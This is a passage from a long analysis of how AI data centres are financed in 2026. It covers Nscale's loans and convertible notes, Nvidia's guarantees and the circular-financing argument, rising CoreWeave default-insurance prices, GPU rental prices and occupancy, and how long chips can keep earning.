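The neoclouds' revenue is weak evidence of demand for AI, because it mostly comes from other AI companies. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude, and Anthropic pays $50 of that to rent computing power from a neocloud. The two companies report $150 in revenue, but the bank spent only $100. Spending by customers outside the industry is therefore the better measure. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, though some of these, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, are part of the industry themselves.

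The claim about share sales doesn't fit Anthropic's past. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion in total before the IPO and still had about $131 billion. Customers rather than shareholders have paid for most of its computing so far. The claim fits OpenAI's 2025 accounts much better, because revenue covered only 38% of costs.

Anthropic's future payments are less certain. In the no-growth example above, it would need about $200 billion from its savings by the end of 2030, and investors provided nearly all of those savings. Its suppliers would still receive their full rent for years after demand stopped growing, so a neocloud's revenue could look healthy for some time after its tenants began renting more computing power than they needed.

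Anthropic, Nscale's largest tenant, could also lose revenue even if demand for AI lasts. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, and its customers can switch easily. If they moved to a competitor, the world would still need about as much computing power. Nscale has replaced tenants quickly during the shortage, and it could probably do so again if its buildings were ready and the chips in them suited the new customer.

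So far, the revenue is real, and outside customers pay for much of it. But most of that revenue is less than a year old, while Anthropic has made commitments that last up to 20 years. Longer customer contracts would be better evidence of lasting demand than another quarter of fast growth.

### The five companies side by side

| | What it sells | Listing | Latest revenue and result | Contracts or commitments | Largest dependence |
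|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | Rented AI chips | Postponed to 2027 | $307.5m; net loss of $1.69bn (first nine months of 2026) | $105.8bn from customers | Microsoft and Anthropic, up to $88.4bn of its contracts |
| CoreWeave | Rented AI chips | March 2025 | $3.66bn; net loss of $709m (third quarter of 2026) | $132.5bn from customers | One customer with 30% of revenue |
| Cerebras | Its own AI chips, sold or rented | May 2026 | $210.8m (third quarter of 2026); net profit of $238m in 2025, thanks to one-off gains | Over $20bn from OpenAI | OpenAI, and two Abu Dhabi customers with 86% of 2025 revenue |
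| Anthropic | Access to AI models | November 2026 | $17.0bn; operating loss of $567m, net loss of $23.3bn (third quarter of 2026) | $900.9bn owed to suppliers; $10.8bn from customers | Suppliers of computing power, especially Google, SpaceX and Amazon |
| OpenAI | Access to AI models | Confidential filing; plans to list in 2027 | $13.07bn; net loss of $60.4bn (2025, press reports) | About $1.4tn to suppliers (Altman, November 2025) | Microsoft, close to half of 2025 costs |

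The column on contracts and commitments lists what customers have promised to pay Nscale, CoreWeave and Cerebras, but for Anthropic and OpenAI it mainly lists what they have promised to pay others. For the first three companies, a larger number is good news for shareholders if the company can deliver. Adding up the column would count some money twice, because the $44.6 billion Anthropic has promised to pay Nscale is in both companies' totals.

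The companies' revenue and results are hard to compare because they cover periods of three, nine and twelve months. Net losses are especially hard to compare, since changes in the value of notes and shares are the largest factor in several of them. The companies also depend on others for different things. Nscale would lose income if Microsoft or Anthropic left, while Anthropic would lose computing power if Google failed to deliver, and might then be unable to serve customers willing to pay.

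## How lenders and Nvidia finance the data centres

Nscale has to buy chips months before Microsoft or Anthropic pays rent on them, and it borrows much of the money. In 2026 it has arranged up to $5.35 billion of loans and credit lines, plus up to $3.36 billion of notes that can convert into shares.

| Month of 2026 | Type of borrowing | Maximum | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Delayed-draw loan | $1.4bn | Chips in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain |
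| July | Revolving credit line | $0.9bn | Cash that Nscale can borrow, repay and borrow again |
| August | Delayed-draw loan | $1.85bn | Chips and related equipment in Ward County, Texas |
| August | Delayed-draw loan | $1.2bn | Chips and building work in Madison, North Carolina |
| September | Convertible notes | $3.36bn | Cash from Nvidia and other investors before the IPO |

### How a loan backed by chips works

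When a company borrows in its own name, lenders can usually claim against everything it owns. Neoclouds often use project finance for chips instead. The neocloud sets up a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle (SPV), for one site. The SPV owns the chips, signs the loan, and normally holds the customer's contract. According to Nscale, the borrower in Texas is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC.

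The lenders release Nscale's February loan in stages as the company installs hardware, mostly for customers who have already signed contracts, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*. This means the lenders don't fund chips that never arrive.

Once the chips are running, the customer's rent repays the loan. The rent typically goes into an account that the lenders control. The SPV pays its running costs, then the interest and an instalment of the loan, and passes what is left to the neocloud. Suppose an SPV buys $100 million of chips, borrowing $75 million at 8% over five years. It collects $30 million of rent a year and spends $5 million on running costs. The lenders receive about $19 million and the neocloud gets the remaining $6 million. The rent could fall by about a fifth before the SPV missed a payment.

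Both August loans are senior secured, so the lenders have first claim on the assets behind them. Both also have investment-grade ratings, which are given to debt considered unlikely to default. The Energy Mag reports that Nscale did not disclose the interest rates, repayment dates, exact ratings or initial sums drawn. Nscale also did not mention recourse in its announcement, meaning the lenders' right to pursue Nscale itself if the SPV can't pay.

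The North Carolina loan comes to $30 million per megawatt, compared with less than $7 million for the Texas loan. Chips for the Monarch campus should cost about $35 million per megawatt, and at that price the Texas loan would pay for only about a fifth of its site's chips. Nscale must be planning to cover the rest with further loans, its own cash or advance payments from Microsoft, the site's customer. The North Carolina loan would pay for most of the chips there, which is surprising because Nscale hasn't publicly named a main customer for the site, though the lenders may know of one.

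Nscale rents the Texas site from the bitcoin miner Ionic Digital. The lease runs for ten and a half years, to January 2037, and should bring Ionic about $1.95 billion, or $186 million a year. Nvidia guarantees up to $860.3 million of the first five years' rent, which is nearly all of it, and Nscale's parent company guarantees the later years. Microsoft's contracts with Nscale run only until 2033. Unless Microsoft renews or another tenant replaces it, Nscale will owe Ionic at least three more years of rent, or about $560 million, with no income from the site.

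### The notes that Nscale sold before its IPO

Project lenders rarely pay for a whole site, so Nscale also needs money it can spend anywhere. In early September it was in talks to raise up to $3.5 billion, including $1.5 billion of convertible notes led by the investment firm Third Point and about $2 billion from Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026).

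The final round was slightly smaller. 杨 (2026) reports in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* that Nscale agreed on 15 September to issue $2.1 billion of unsecured convertible notes. Nvidia was to buy a further $1 billion of notes or non-voting shares, in a deal due to close on 16 November. Nscale had issued $2.36 billion of notes by 25 September, so Nvidia's purchase would bring the total to $3.36 billion.

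Dina reports that Nscale's September filing disclosed $1 billion from Nvidia, but the November amendment put Nvidia's commitment at $2 billion. That is about 60% of the round, which leaves roughly $1.4 billion from other investors.

Nscale's notes convert into shares at a double-digit discount to the IPO price, with a cap at a company value of $30 billion, according to *Nscale Pre-IPO $3.5B Targets NYSE as Compute Landlord Thesis Reaches Public Markets* (Park, 2026). Holders of such notes normally get whichever price is lower. If the discount were 15% and Nscale listed at a value of $20 billion, the notes would convert at a value of $17 billion. If it listed at $50 billion, the cap would apply and noteholders would pay 40% less than new shareholders.

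These terms protect noteholders against a low IPO price, but not against a long wait for an IPO. Until Nscale lists, noteholders hold the unsecured debt of a company that needs to borrow much more.

### Who loses first if a tenant leaves

Suppose a neocloud's only site cost $100 million. Shareholders provided $10 million, investors in the parent company's notes $20 million, and project lenders $70 million, which they lent to the SPV without recourse to the parent. The neocloud misses a deadline, so the tenant leaves and owes nothing more. The losses then depend on what the site and its used chips are still worth.

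| Value of the site and chips | Shareholders lose | Noteholders lose | Project lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95m | $5m | nothing | nothing |
| $80m | $10m | $10m | nothing |
| $60m | $10m | $20m | $10m |

The noteholders lose money before the project lenders because the parent company gets only what remains in the SPV after the loan is repaid. CoreWeave's ordinary bondholders similarly rank behind its project lenders. Investors can therefore treat CoreWeave's bonds as very risky even when a loan to one of its projects is fairly safe, and the same could be true of Nscale.

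In practice, a tenant that leaves without a contractual right to do so still owes the rent under a take-or-pay contract. A neocloud with several sites can also use income from one to support another, so losing a small tenant might cost the noteholders nothing, but the loss of Anthropic or Microsoft would be much harder to cover.

Nvidia could lose in several ways at once if Nscale lost the tenant in Texas. Its shares in Nscale would fall in value, and the notes it holds might not be repaid in full. If Nscale stopped paying Ionic, Nvidia would also owe the rent, even if the project lenders had lost nothing. It would lose future chip sales too, but would keep the money for chips Nscale had already bought.

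### Nvidia supports its customers on a much larger scale

Nscale relies heavily on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia owns more than 5% of the company in non-voting shares. Nvidia got the stake through warrants that Nscale issued in its 2025 Series B round.

Nvidia has similar arrangements with many other companies. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens Nvidia to "something of a central bank" for companies that expand its market beyond the tech giants. The $170 billion total includes up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion of investments, according to *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026). Some of the guarantees commit Nvidia to pay landlords if tenants default. Nvidia has also promised to buy computing capacity from some of the companies.

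The $164.5 billion is the most Nvidia might have to pay, and it may never pay most of it. Nvidia earned about $65 billion in net income in its latest quarter, so even the whole $170 billion would equal about eight months of profit. But many of the claims would probably arrive when neoclouds had stopped buying chips and Nvidia's profit was falling.

In August Nvidia announced a $105 billion guarantee behind an OpenAI campus in Ohio. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026). *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes $105 billion of residual value guarantees, apparently the same deal. A guarantee of this kind pays out if an asset is later worth less than an agreed amount. The guarantee ends if the company Nvidia backs obtains a sufficient credit rating,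 because lenders should then be willing to rely on that company alone.

### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

The argument that circular financing has inflated demand has three premises:

1. Nvidia gives money or guarantees to companies that buy its chips.
2. With this support, the companies buy more chips than they otherwise could.
3. The final users of AI will not pay enough to cover the cost of those extra chips.

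If all three are true, Nvidia's sales overstate lasting demand, and some of the losses will come back to Nvidia.

The payments and guarantees are documented, and they probably increase chip purchases. Nscale has contracted for about 194,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which would cost roughly $21 billion at the price in Monarch's planning documents. Nvidia's $2 billion alone would pay for only about a tenth of them. But if lenders added four dollars for every dollar from Nvidia, that $2 billion would support $10 billion of purchases, or nearly half the total. A supplier can therefore have a large effect on its own sales with a fairly small investment.

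Ordinary supplier finance has the same effect. A carmaker that lends to its customers sells more cars, which is fine if the customers want the cars and repay the loans. The argument therefore depends on whether the final users will pay enough.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the criticism "ridiculous" in July (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*). In October he described neocloud demand as "off the charts" (Dina, 2026, *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’*). Colette Kress, the finance chief, gave a more specific answer in November, when she was also interim chief executive after Huang's resignation. She said the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

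Kress's condition makes Nvidia less likely to end up guaranteeing an abandoned site. But lenders may be willing to finance the campus only because Nvidia promises a guarantee. Huang's claim addresses the final premise, and the shortage of capacity in 2026 supports it, but that shortage is weak evidence of what demand will be when the new sites are several years old.

Who pays to rent the chips is better evidence. Microsoft is the customer for the Texas chips, and it has a large and profitable business of its own. Nvidia's rent guarantee helped Nscale secure the building, but Nvidia isn't paying for Microsoft's use of it. That looks like ordinary supplier finance. It would be very different if Nvidia had to honour a promise to buy capacity that no one else wanted, because it would then be paying for chips it had recorded as sold.

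Outside investors put about $1.4 billion into Nscale's notes, so Nvidia was not alone in thinking the company worth backing. Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator, is a more worrying case. Nvidia already backed it, and was in talks to invest more after Firmus tried and failed to list. Nvidia may be replacing investors who thought the price too high, although those investors may not have doubted that customers want the computing power.

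### Lenders grew more cautious during 2026

Borrowing for AI data centres was getting cheaper in June 2026. Applied Digital, which builds them, raised $1.59 billion at 7% for a site that CoreWeave would use, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). By October investors were far more worried.

The price of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, shows the change at CoreWeave. It is quoted as a yearly percentage of the insured debt, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The prices below come from several data providers, so small differences between them mean little.

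| 2026 | Price in basis points | Yearly cost of insuring $10m of CoreWeave debt |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | 547 | $547,000 |
| 12 October | 881 | $881,000 |
| Later that week | about 1,200 | $1.2m |
| 25 November | 1,314 | $1.3m |

*CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) gives the record price reached in November by credit default swaps on CoreWeave, which insure investors against a default. The price implies about a 68% chance of default over five years if investors expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, the usual assumption. This is probably too high as a forecast, because sellers of the insurance also want payment for taking an uncertain risk. If that payment made up half of the price, the implied chance of default would be about 42%, which is still very high.

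CoreWeave's bonds fell too. It had sold $2.75 billion of them in April at 9.75% interest, and in mid-October they traded at 81 cents on the dollar, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). A buyer at that price would earn more than 15% a year if CoreWeave paid in full. The bonds are rated in the B category, but the analyst Brian Therien said they were trading more like bonds in the lower CCC category. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that another CoreWeave bond yielded more than 16% by early November.

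The fall in the price doesn't raise CoreWeave's interest payments on these bonds, which stay at about $268 million a year. But if it has to replace them while investors still want 15%, interest on the same debt would rise to about $413 million a year. CoreWeave told MarketWatch that its backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations". Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes act irrationally, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026).

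Interest rates explain part of the fall. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5.3% on 14 October after a high inflation figure, and higher government yields tend to push down all bond prices. But the price of default insurance, which mainly reflects the borrower's own risk, had more than doubled since June. The average American junk bond (one rated below investment grade) yielded only about 8%, so investors were singling out CoreWeave and other weak borrowers.

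Several other companies had to accept worse terms:

- **CleanSpark**, a bitcoin miner developing a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with interest of 7.875%. It also agreed to repay some of the debt early. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* describes these as big concessions.
- **QTS**, a data-centre operator that Blackstone owns, cut a planned debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million. Some investors wanted a higher yield and others already held a lot of QTS debt, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026). Blackstone chose to borrow less rather than pay more.
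- **Nebius**, a neocloud, took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for the junk-bond market to improve, as Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports. It will have to repay or replace that loan within a year.

Meta is a strong tenant for CleanSpark, but a good customer was no longer enough to reassure investors, who worried about whether the developer could finish the site. 董 reports in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that all four junk-rated data-centre bond sales between July and the early autumn were at a discount, compared with three of the ten before that. Three large banks had also become choosier about project loans. But no major deal had collapsed by then, and developers were still willing to pay more to open sites quickly.

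Nscale closed its Texas and North Carolina loans at the end of August, before the worst of this. It still has to raise at least $30 billion for Monarch, and may have to pay more for that money.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. The Bank is concerned that trouble at one company could spread to others through the loans, leases and guarantees that connect them.

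At Nscale's Texas site, Microsoft pays Nscale, which has to pay its lenders and Ionic, a bitcoin miner. Nvidia sells the chips, guarantees the rent Nscale owes Ionic, owns part of Nscale and holds its notes. If Nscale failed, Ionic, Nvidia and several lenders could all lose money. An investor in any of them would need to read several sets of documents, some of them private, to work out how much it could lose.

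The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It puts hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Many of those commitments are leases and guarantees for SPVs, so they don't appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts.

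The Bank said AI investment had supported global growth, and that market swings had so far had a limited effect on the rest of the financial system. It did not conclude that companies are overbuilding. Its warning would matter even if demand lasted, because a company with good customers can still fail if its lenders are dealing with losses elsewhere and won't renew its loans.

### What lenders know, and where they can go wrong

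Lenders to a project can study customer contracts that the public never sees, and they lose their own money if they are wrong. Their willingness to finance Nscale's Texas chips is therefore good evidence that Microsoft is likely to pay its rent. It is much weaker evidence of lasting demand for AI, because if the rent repays the loan in five years, the lenders don't depend on demand for the site after that.

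Lenders may also be relying on Nvidia's guarantee, which gives them less reason to examine the data centre's prospects. Banks earn fees for arranging loans and can often sell the debt to other investors. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs arranged both of Nscale's August loans and are working on its IPO, so they have an interest in Nscale continuing to raise money.

A more serious risk is that many loans could go bad together. A lender's loans to ten neoclouds could all depend on rent from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may spread its risk less than they appear to. If those two companies cut their spending, the lender would have to sell used chips at the same time as other lenders, possibly for far less than it had assumed. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks, could finance about $1 trillion of AI infrastructure. It urges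 lenders to limit their exposure before construction accelerates further, according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt probably rose more between June and November than the change in the company's prospects justified, so investors were probably too relaxed in June or too frightened in November. CoreWeave's revenue and backlog both grew in the third quarter. If lenders are now too cautious, they could refuse to finance sites that already have tenants. According to 董, borrowing costs are already almost high enough to leave some projects only breaking even. Fewer new sites would reduce the risk of overbuilding and help the neoclouds that already have chips running, but Nscale still has to build most of its capacity.

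## Evidence from the use, price and lifespan of AI chips

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that lenders had become wary of neoclouds by November 2026, but that chip rents had risen during the year. Rents are a more direct test of overbuilding than bond prices, because a company with idle chips will usually cut its price to find a customer.

The industry quotes rents in dollars per GPU-hour, the price of using one chip for one hour. From oldest to newest, the Nvidia chips in the figures below are the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022), the H200, and the Blackwell-generation B200 and B300.

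### What customers pay for an hour

The H100 rental market has already been through one boom and slump. H100s cost $8 an hour in 2023, for customers who could get them, and less than $2 on several resale markets by October 2024 (Cheah 2024, *$2 H100s*). The research firm SemiAnalysis has a longer price record. It collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces, and surveys companies about their H100 contracts (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*).

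| H100 rent per hour | Composite index | One-year contracts, middle half of prices |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65 to $3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90 to $2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45 to $1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00 to $2.70 |

The midpoint rent for chips on one-year contracts fell by 43% between late 2023 and October 2025, then rose by 38% in five months. AI use grew throughout the decline, so rents fell because supply grew even faster. Nscale's customers could likewise want more computing every year and still pay less for each chip.

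The composite index barely moved in early 2026, although contract prices jumped and H100s available to rent without a contract had sold out by February. Hyperscalers have the most weight in the index and may change their prices less often than smaller sellers. A price index can also understate a shortage because it doesn't count customers who find nothing to rent.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models, wider use of open models, and fundraising by AI developers. Fundraising is the least reassuring of these causes, because a developer that has just raised money can rent a lot of chips before it has customers.

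Several companies published prices for newer chips in the autumn. The September figures come from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, as reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The others come from Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which also lists chip rents, and from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

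| Rent per hour | Ornn, 7 September | Silicon Data, about 21 November | EconoTimes, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | | $1.64 | |
| H100 | $3.28 | $3.10 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.56 | | $6.88 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $6.94 | $9.52 |
| B300 | | $7.59 | $10.85 |

The two November prices for the B200 differ by 37%, far more than rents could plausibly have moved in a week, so the table can't be used to judge the trend between September and November. EconoTimes calls its figures "implied" prices and doesn't name the index behind them. The choice of measure matters a great deal even for one chip in one week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that neoclouds were renting out H100s at $2.74 an hour in mid-October transactions, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53.

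These indexes are also a poor guide to deals as large as Nscale's, whose terms are private. If Anthropic pays the full $44.6 billion for six years and gets about 147,000 chips at the Monarch campus, it will pay about $5.80 per GPU-hour. That is less than the November rental price of a B200, even though the Vera Rubin chips at Monarch will be newer and faster. Customers who commit for years normally get a discount, so the rent doesn't look inflated by 2026 standards.

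### Signs of spare capacity in late November

Parekh reports that SpaceX, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power, cut the rent it charges for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and that Anthropic handed back some chips. The new price is still slightly above every price in the table, so the cut brought an unusually expensive supplier closer to the rest of the market. The returned chips are more worrying for neoclouds. But Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing, and it would make sense to give up the most expensive capacity first even if it still needed more chips overall.

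SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has chips to rent out, so he has a reason to deny that prices are falling, but the distinction makes sense. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, and few suppliers can offer that, whereas many can offer a few hundred chips. If Musk is right, Nscale's large sites are better protected from falling rents than a small neocloud's.

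Some AI start-ups may have rented more servers than they need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said that start-ups were quietly looking for others to take over their servers. Overbuilding would first appear this way under take-or-pay contracts, because the customer takes the first loss. The brokers' accounts don't establish how common this is, and brokers may hear more from companies with spare chips than from those that are short of them.

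Politics may also have added to the supply. After a new US rule on chips, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told neoclouds they won't supply any neocloud that rents capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Parekh expects the restrictions to free up chips for American developers in the short term. Rents could therefore fall even if demand for AI doesn't, but neoclouds that had Chinese tenants would still have to find new ones.

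### How full the data centres are

Ornn also measures occupancy, the share of listed chips that customers are renting. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that A100 occupancy rose from 74% on 1 March 2026 to 90% on 1 September. The number of A100s listed grew by 13% over the same six months, so the number rented grew by about 37%. The rent rose by 20%. Demand must have increased, because extra supply alone would have pushed the rent down.

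This is strong evidence of demand for a six-year-old chip, but it covers only part of the market. Ornn tracks chips that providers offer on demand, not those that hyperscalers keep for themselves or those on long contracts. Rented chips may also sit idle. If a developer rents 1,000 chips for a launch but runs only 600 in a normal week, occupancy is still 100%.

Vacancy rates for data centres, which property firms publish, are even further removed from actual use. They measure the share of space without a tenant, so a neocloud that leases an empty hall lowers the vacancy rate before it installs any chips. Low vacancy is good for landlords but is weaker evidence of AI demand, because the tenant may be a neocloud still looking for customers.

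Waiting times for electricity have a similar weakness as evidence. Nscale's site at Loughton in Essex shows that the waits are real, and Cerebras has said that a lack of data-centre capacity limited its sales. But developers can apply for power at several sites when they intend to build at only one, so the queue for grid connections overstates how much they will build. The delays do limit overbuilding for now, because chips without power can't add to the supply of computing power.

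### A shortage now and demand in six years

A high rent today mostly reflects how many chips are available today. Nscale needs to know what customers will pay in 2028 and after, and prices for contracts of different lengths give some idea. Suppose a chip rents for $10 an hour on a one-year contract and $8 an hour on a two-year contract. The implied price for the second year is $6 an hour, since $10 and $6 average $8.

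The table shows the same calculation for Ornn's estimates from August and September 2026. Each figure is a percentage of the rent on a one-month contract.

| Chip | First year | Second and third years | Fourth and fifth years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 93% | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 86% | 59% | 47% |
| H200 | 80% | 36% | 33% |
| B200 | 98% | 55% | 31% |
| B300 | 81% | 51% | 43% |

On these estimates, the B200's rent would hardly fall for a year, then drop by almost half, and end at less than a third of its starting level. The market seems to expect the shortage to last about a year. Monarch is due to open in late 2027 or 2028, in the second or third year the estimates cover. By then Anthropic may be able to rent Blackwell chips for much less than it pays today, which would make a missed milestone more dangerous for Nscale.

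Ornn's figures are analysts' estimates, and nobody has to trade at those prices. Other evidence points to a tighter market, at least in the spring. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that data from Silicon Data showed some long contracts costing more than renting on demand, because some companies were desperate to secure chips. Both sets of figures could be right if the rush to secure chips had eased by August, or if a few desperate buyers paid much more than the typical price.

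The expected declines in rent don't necessarily imply a glut. Newer chips will do more work per hour, so a B200 would be worth less in 2030 even in a healthy market. The A100 has already been through most of that decline, which is probably why its expected rent falls so little. A neocloud can make money on a chip whose rent drops by two-thirds if it planned for the drop, but it will have trouble repaying its debt if it borrowed on the assumption that 2026 rents would last.

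### Chip sales measure what builders expect

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres. These sales prove that data-centre builders want chips. People often cite such sales as proof of demand for AI too, but builders buy according to how much use they expect, months before anyone pays to use the AI that runs on the chips.

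Chip sales also depend more on how fast use is growing than on how much use there is. Suppose customers need 100 chips this year and builders, expecting them to need 200 next year, buy 100 more. If customers then need 250 the year after, builders buy only 50, so chip sales halve even though use has grown by 25%. If builders instead expect customers to need 400 that year, they buy 200 and sales double, and it takes a year or more for anyone to find out that customers wanted only 250.

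Nvidia's data-centre sales come to about $431 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate. If buyers spread that cost over six years, one year's purchases add $72 billion to their annual costs, before electricity, buildings and interest. That is a little more than Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. If purchases continued at this rate for six years, the combined annual cost would reach $431 billion. AI developers' revenue doesn't have to cover all of it, since companies such as Google and Meta also use chips to improve search and advertising. But spending at this pace makes sense only if the companies expect AI revenue to grow to several times its current level.

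Hyperscalers are the largest buyers, and their capital expenditure has the same limitation as Nvidia's sales. They do have better information than most, because they can see how customers use their existing data centres. Google's executives said in July that the company was short of computing power. Most hyperscalers also have other profitable businesses, so they can afford a mistake that would bankrupt a neocloud. But they are borrowing heavily, which suggests that their current income no longer covers everything they want to build.

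Cloud providers' backlogs of signed contracts look like better evidence because customers have promised to pay, but a few customers account for a lot of the money. Anthropic alone has committed at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so the backlogs and Nvidia's chip sales partly reflect the same company's plans.

### How many years does a chip keep earning?

The annual cost of this spending depends on how long the chips last. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and assumes they will last six years records a cost of $1.67 billion a year. If it assumes three years, the cost is $3.33 billion a year. The longer assumption therefore raises its reported profit by $1.67 billion in each of the first three years.

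In 2025 Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, reportedly argued that big technology companies were inflating their results by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. If a new generation makes old chips unattractive after two or three years, a company that spreads the cost over six will show healthy profits first and a large loss later. A company that spent $10 billion on chips would still have $5 billion of that on its books after three years, even though hardly anyone wanted the chips.

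Nvidia's Jensen Huang has described the company's chips as durable, productive assets and said that demand to rent them is high. Rents are a better guide than Huang, who sells chips, or Burry, who makes money when share prices fall. In September 2026, when the H100 was about four years old, its rent reached $3.28, up 22% in a month. The A100 was over six years old and 90% occupied. A company that had assumed its first A100s would last three years would have underestimated their life by at least three years.

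But the shortage of new chips has increased demand for old ones. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips have turned to the H100 instead. H100 contract prices fell by 43% from 2023 to 2025, a period that is a better test of what happens when supply catches up. Burry's criticism looked stronger when he made it, near the bottom of that slump, than it does now.

Ornn gives another reason why old chips might last. Some newer AI models run only a small part of the model to answer each question, so they need less powerful hardware. Ornn calculates that one such model, gpt-oss-120b, costs about 12 cents per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) on an A100 in full use, compared with 27 cents on an H100 and 15 on a B200. For an older model that runs in full every time, the cost is 28 cents on the A100 and 16 on the B200. Cheap old chips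 may therefore stay in use for simple work while new ones handle the rest. Ornn's comparison combines tests from different set-ups, and it doesn't show that these models caused the rise in A100 rentals. Ornn also sells data about this market and would gain from more trading in old chips.

Burry can be partly right even if chips last six years, because a chip may earn most of its money early. In an invented example, $10 billion of chips earn $12 billion over six years, after running costs.

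| Year | Earnings after running costs | Profit with a six-year life | Profit with a three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.5bn | $1.83bn | $0.17bn |
| 2 | $3.0bn | $1.33bn | -$0.33bn |
| 3 | $2.5bn | $0.83bn | -$0.83bn |
| 4 | $1.5bn | -$0.17bn | $1.5bn |
| 5 | $1.0bn | -$0.67bn | $1.0bn |
| 6 | $0.5bn | -$1.17bn | $0.5bn |
| Total | $12.0bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |

The chips make a total of $2 billion under both methods, but with a six-year life the company reports a $4 billion profit in the first three years and a $2 billion loss in the next three. An investor who saw only the early accounts would greatly overestimate the company's profitability. A company that buys more chips each year can hide the later losses for a long time, because most of its chips are always in their early years.

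A long contract with a fixed rent avoids this while it runs, but leaves a risk when it ends. If Nscale spreads the cost of its chips over six years and rents them to Microsoft for five, a sixth of the cost is left at the end of the contract. On $10 billion of chips, that is about $1.67 billion, which Nscale must recover in the sixth year from whatever customers it can find.

Scarce electricity could also shorten a chip's life. Suppose a megawatt of power can run either 1,000 old chips that each earn $1.50 an hour or 500 new ones that each earn $6. The new chips bring in $1,500 more each hour, or about $13 million a year. If they cost $25 million, they pay for themselves in about two years. The owner might then scrap old chips that were still making money. In 2026, few owners could get enough new chips to do this, which is another way the chip shortage has kept old chips in use.

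### Does cheaper AI need fewer chips?

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that cost $1,300 one year would cost $100 the next. If customers wanted only a fixed amount of work, spending on it would collapse, and data centres planned around 2026 costs would be half empty.

The usual reply is the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. AI could follow the same pattern. A company that pays for an AI model to check its ten largest contracts might have it check all 10,000 if the price falls far enough. Customers also tend to switch to better models instead of buying last year's performance at a lower price, so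 the average price they pay should fall at a slower rate than Epoch's figure.

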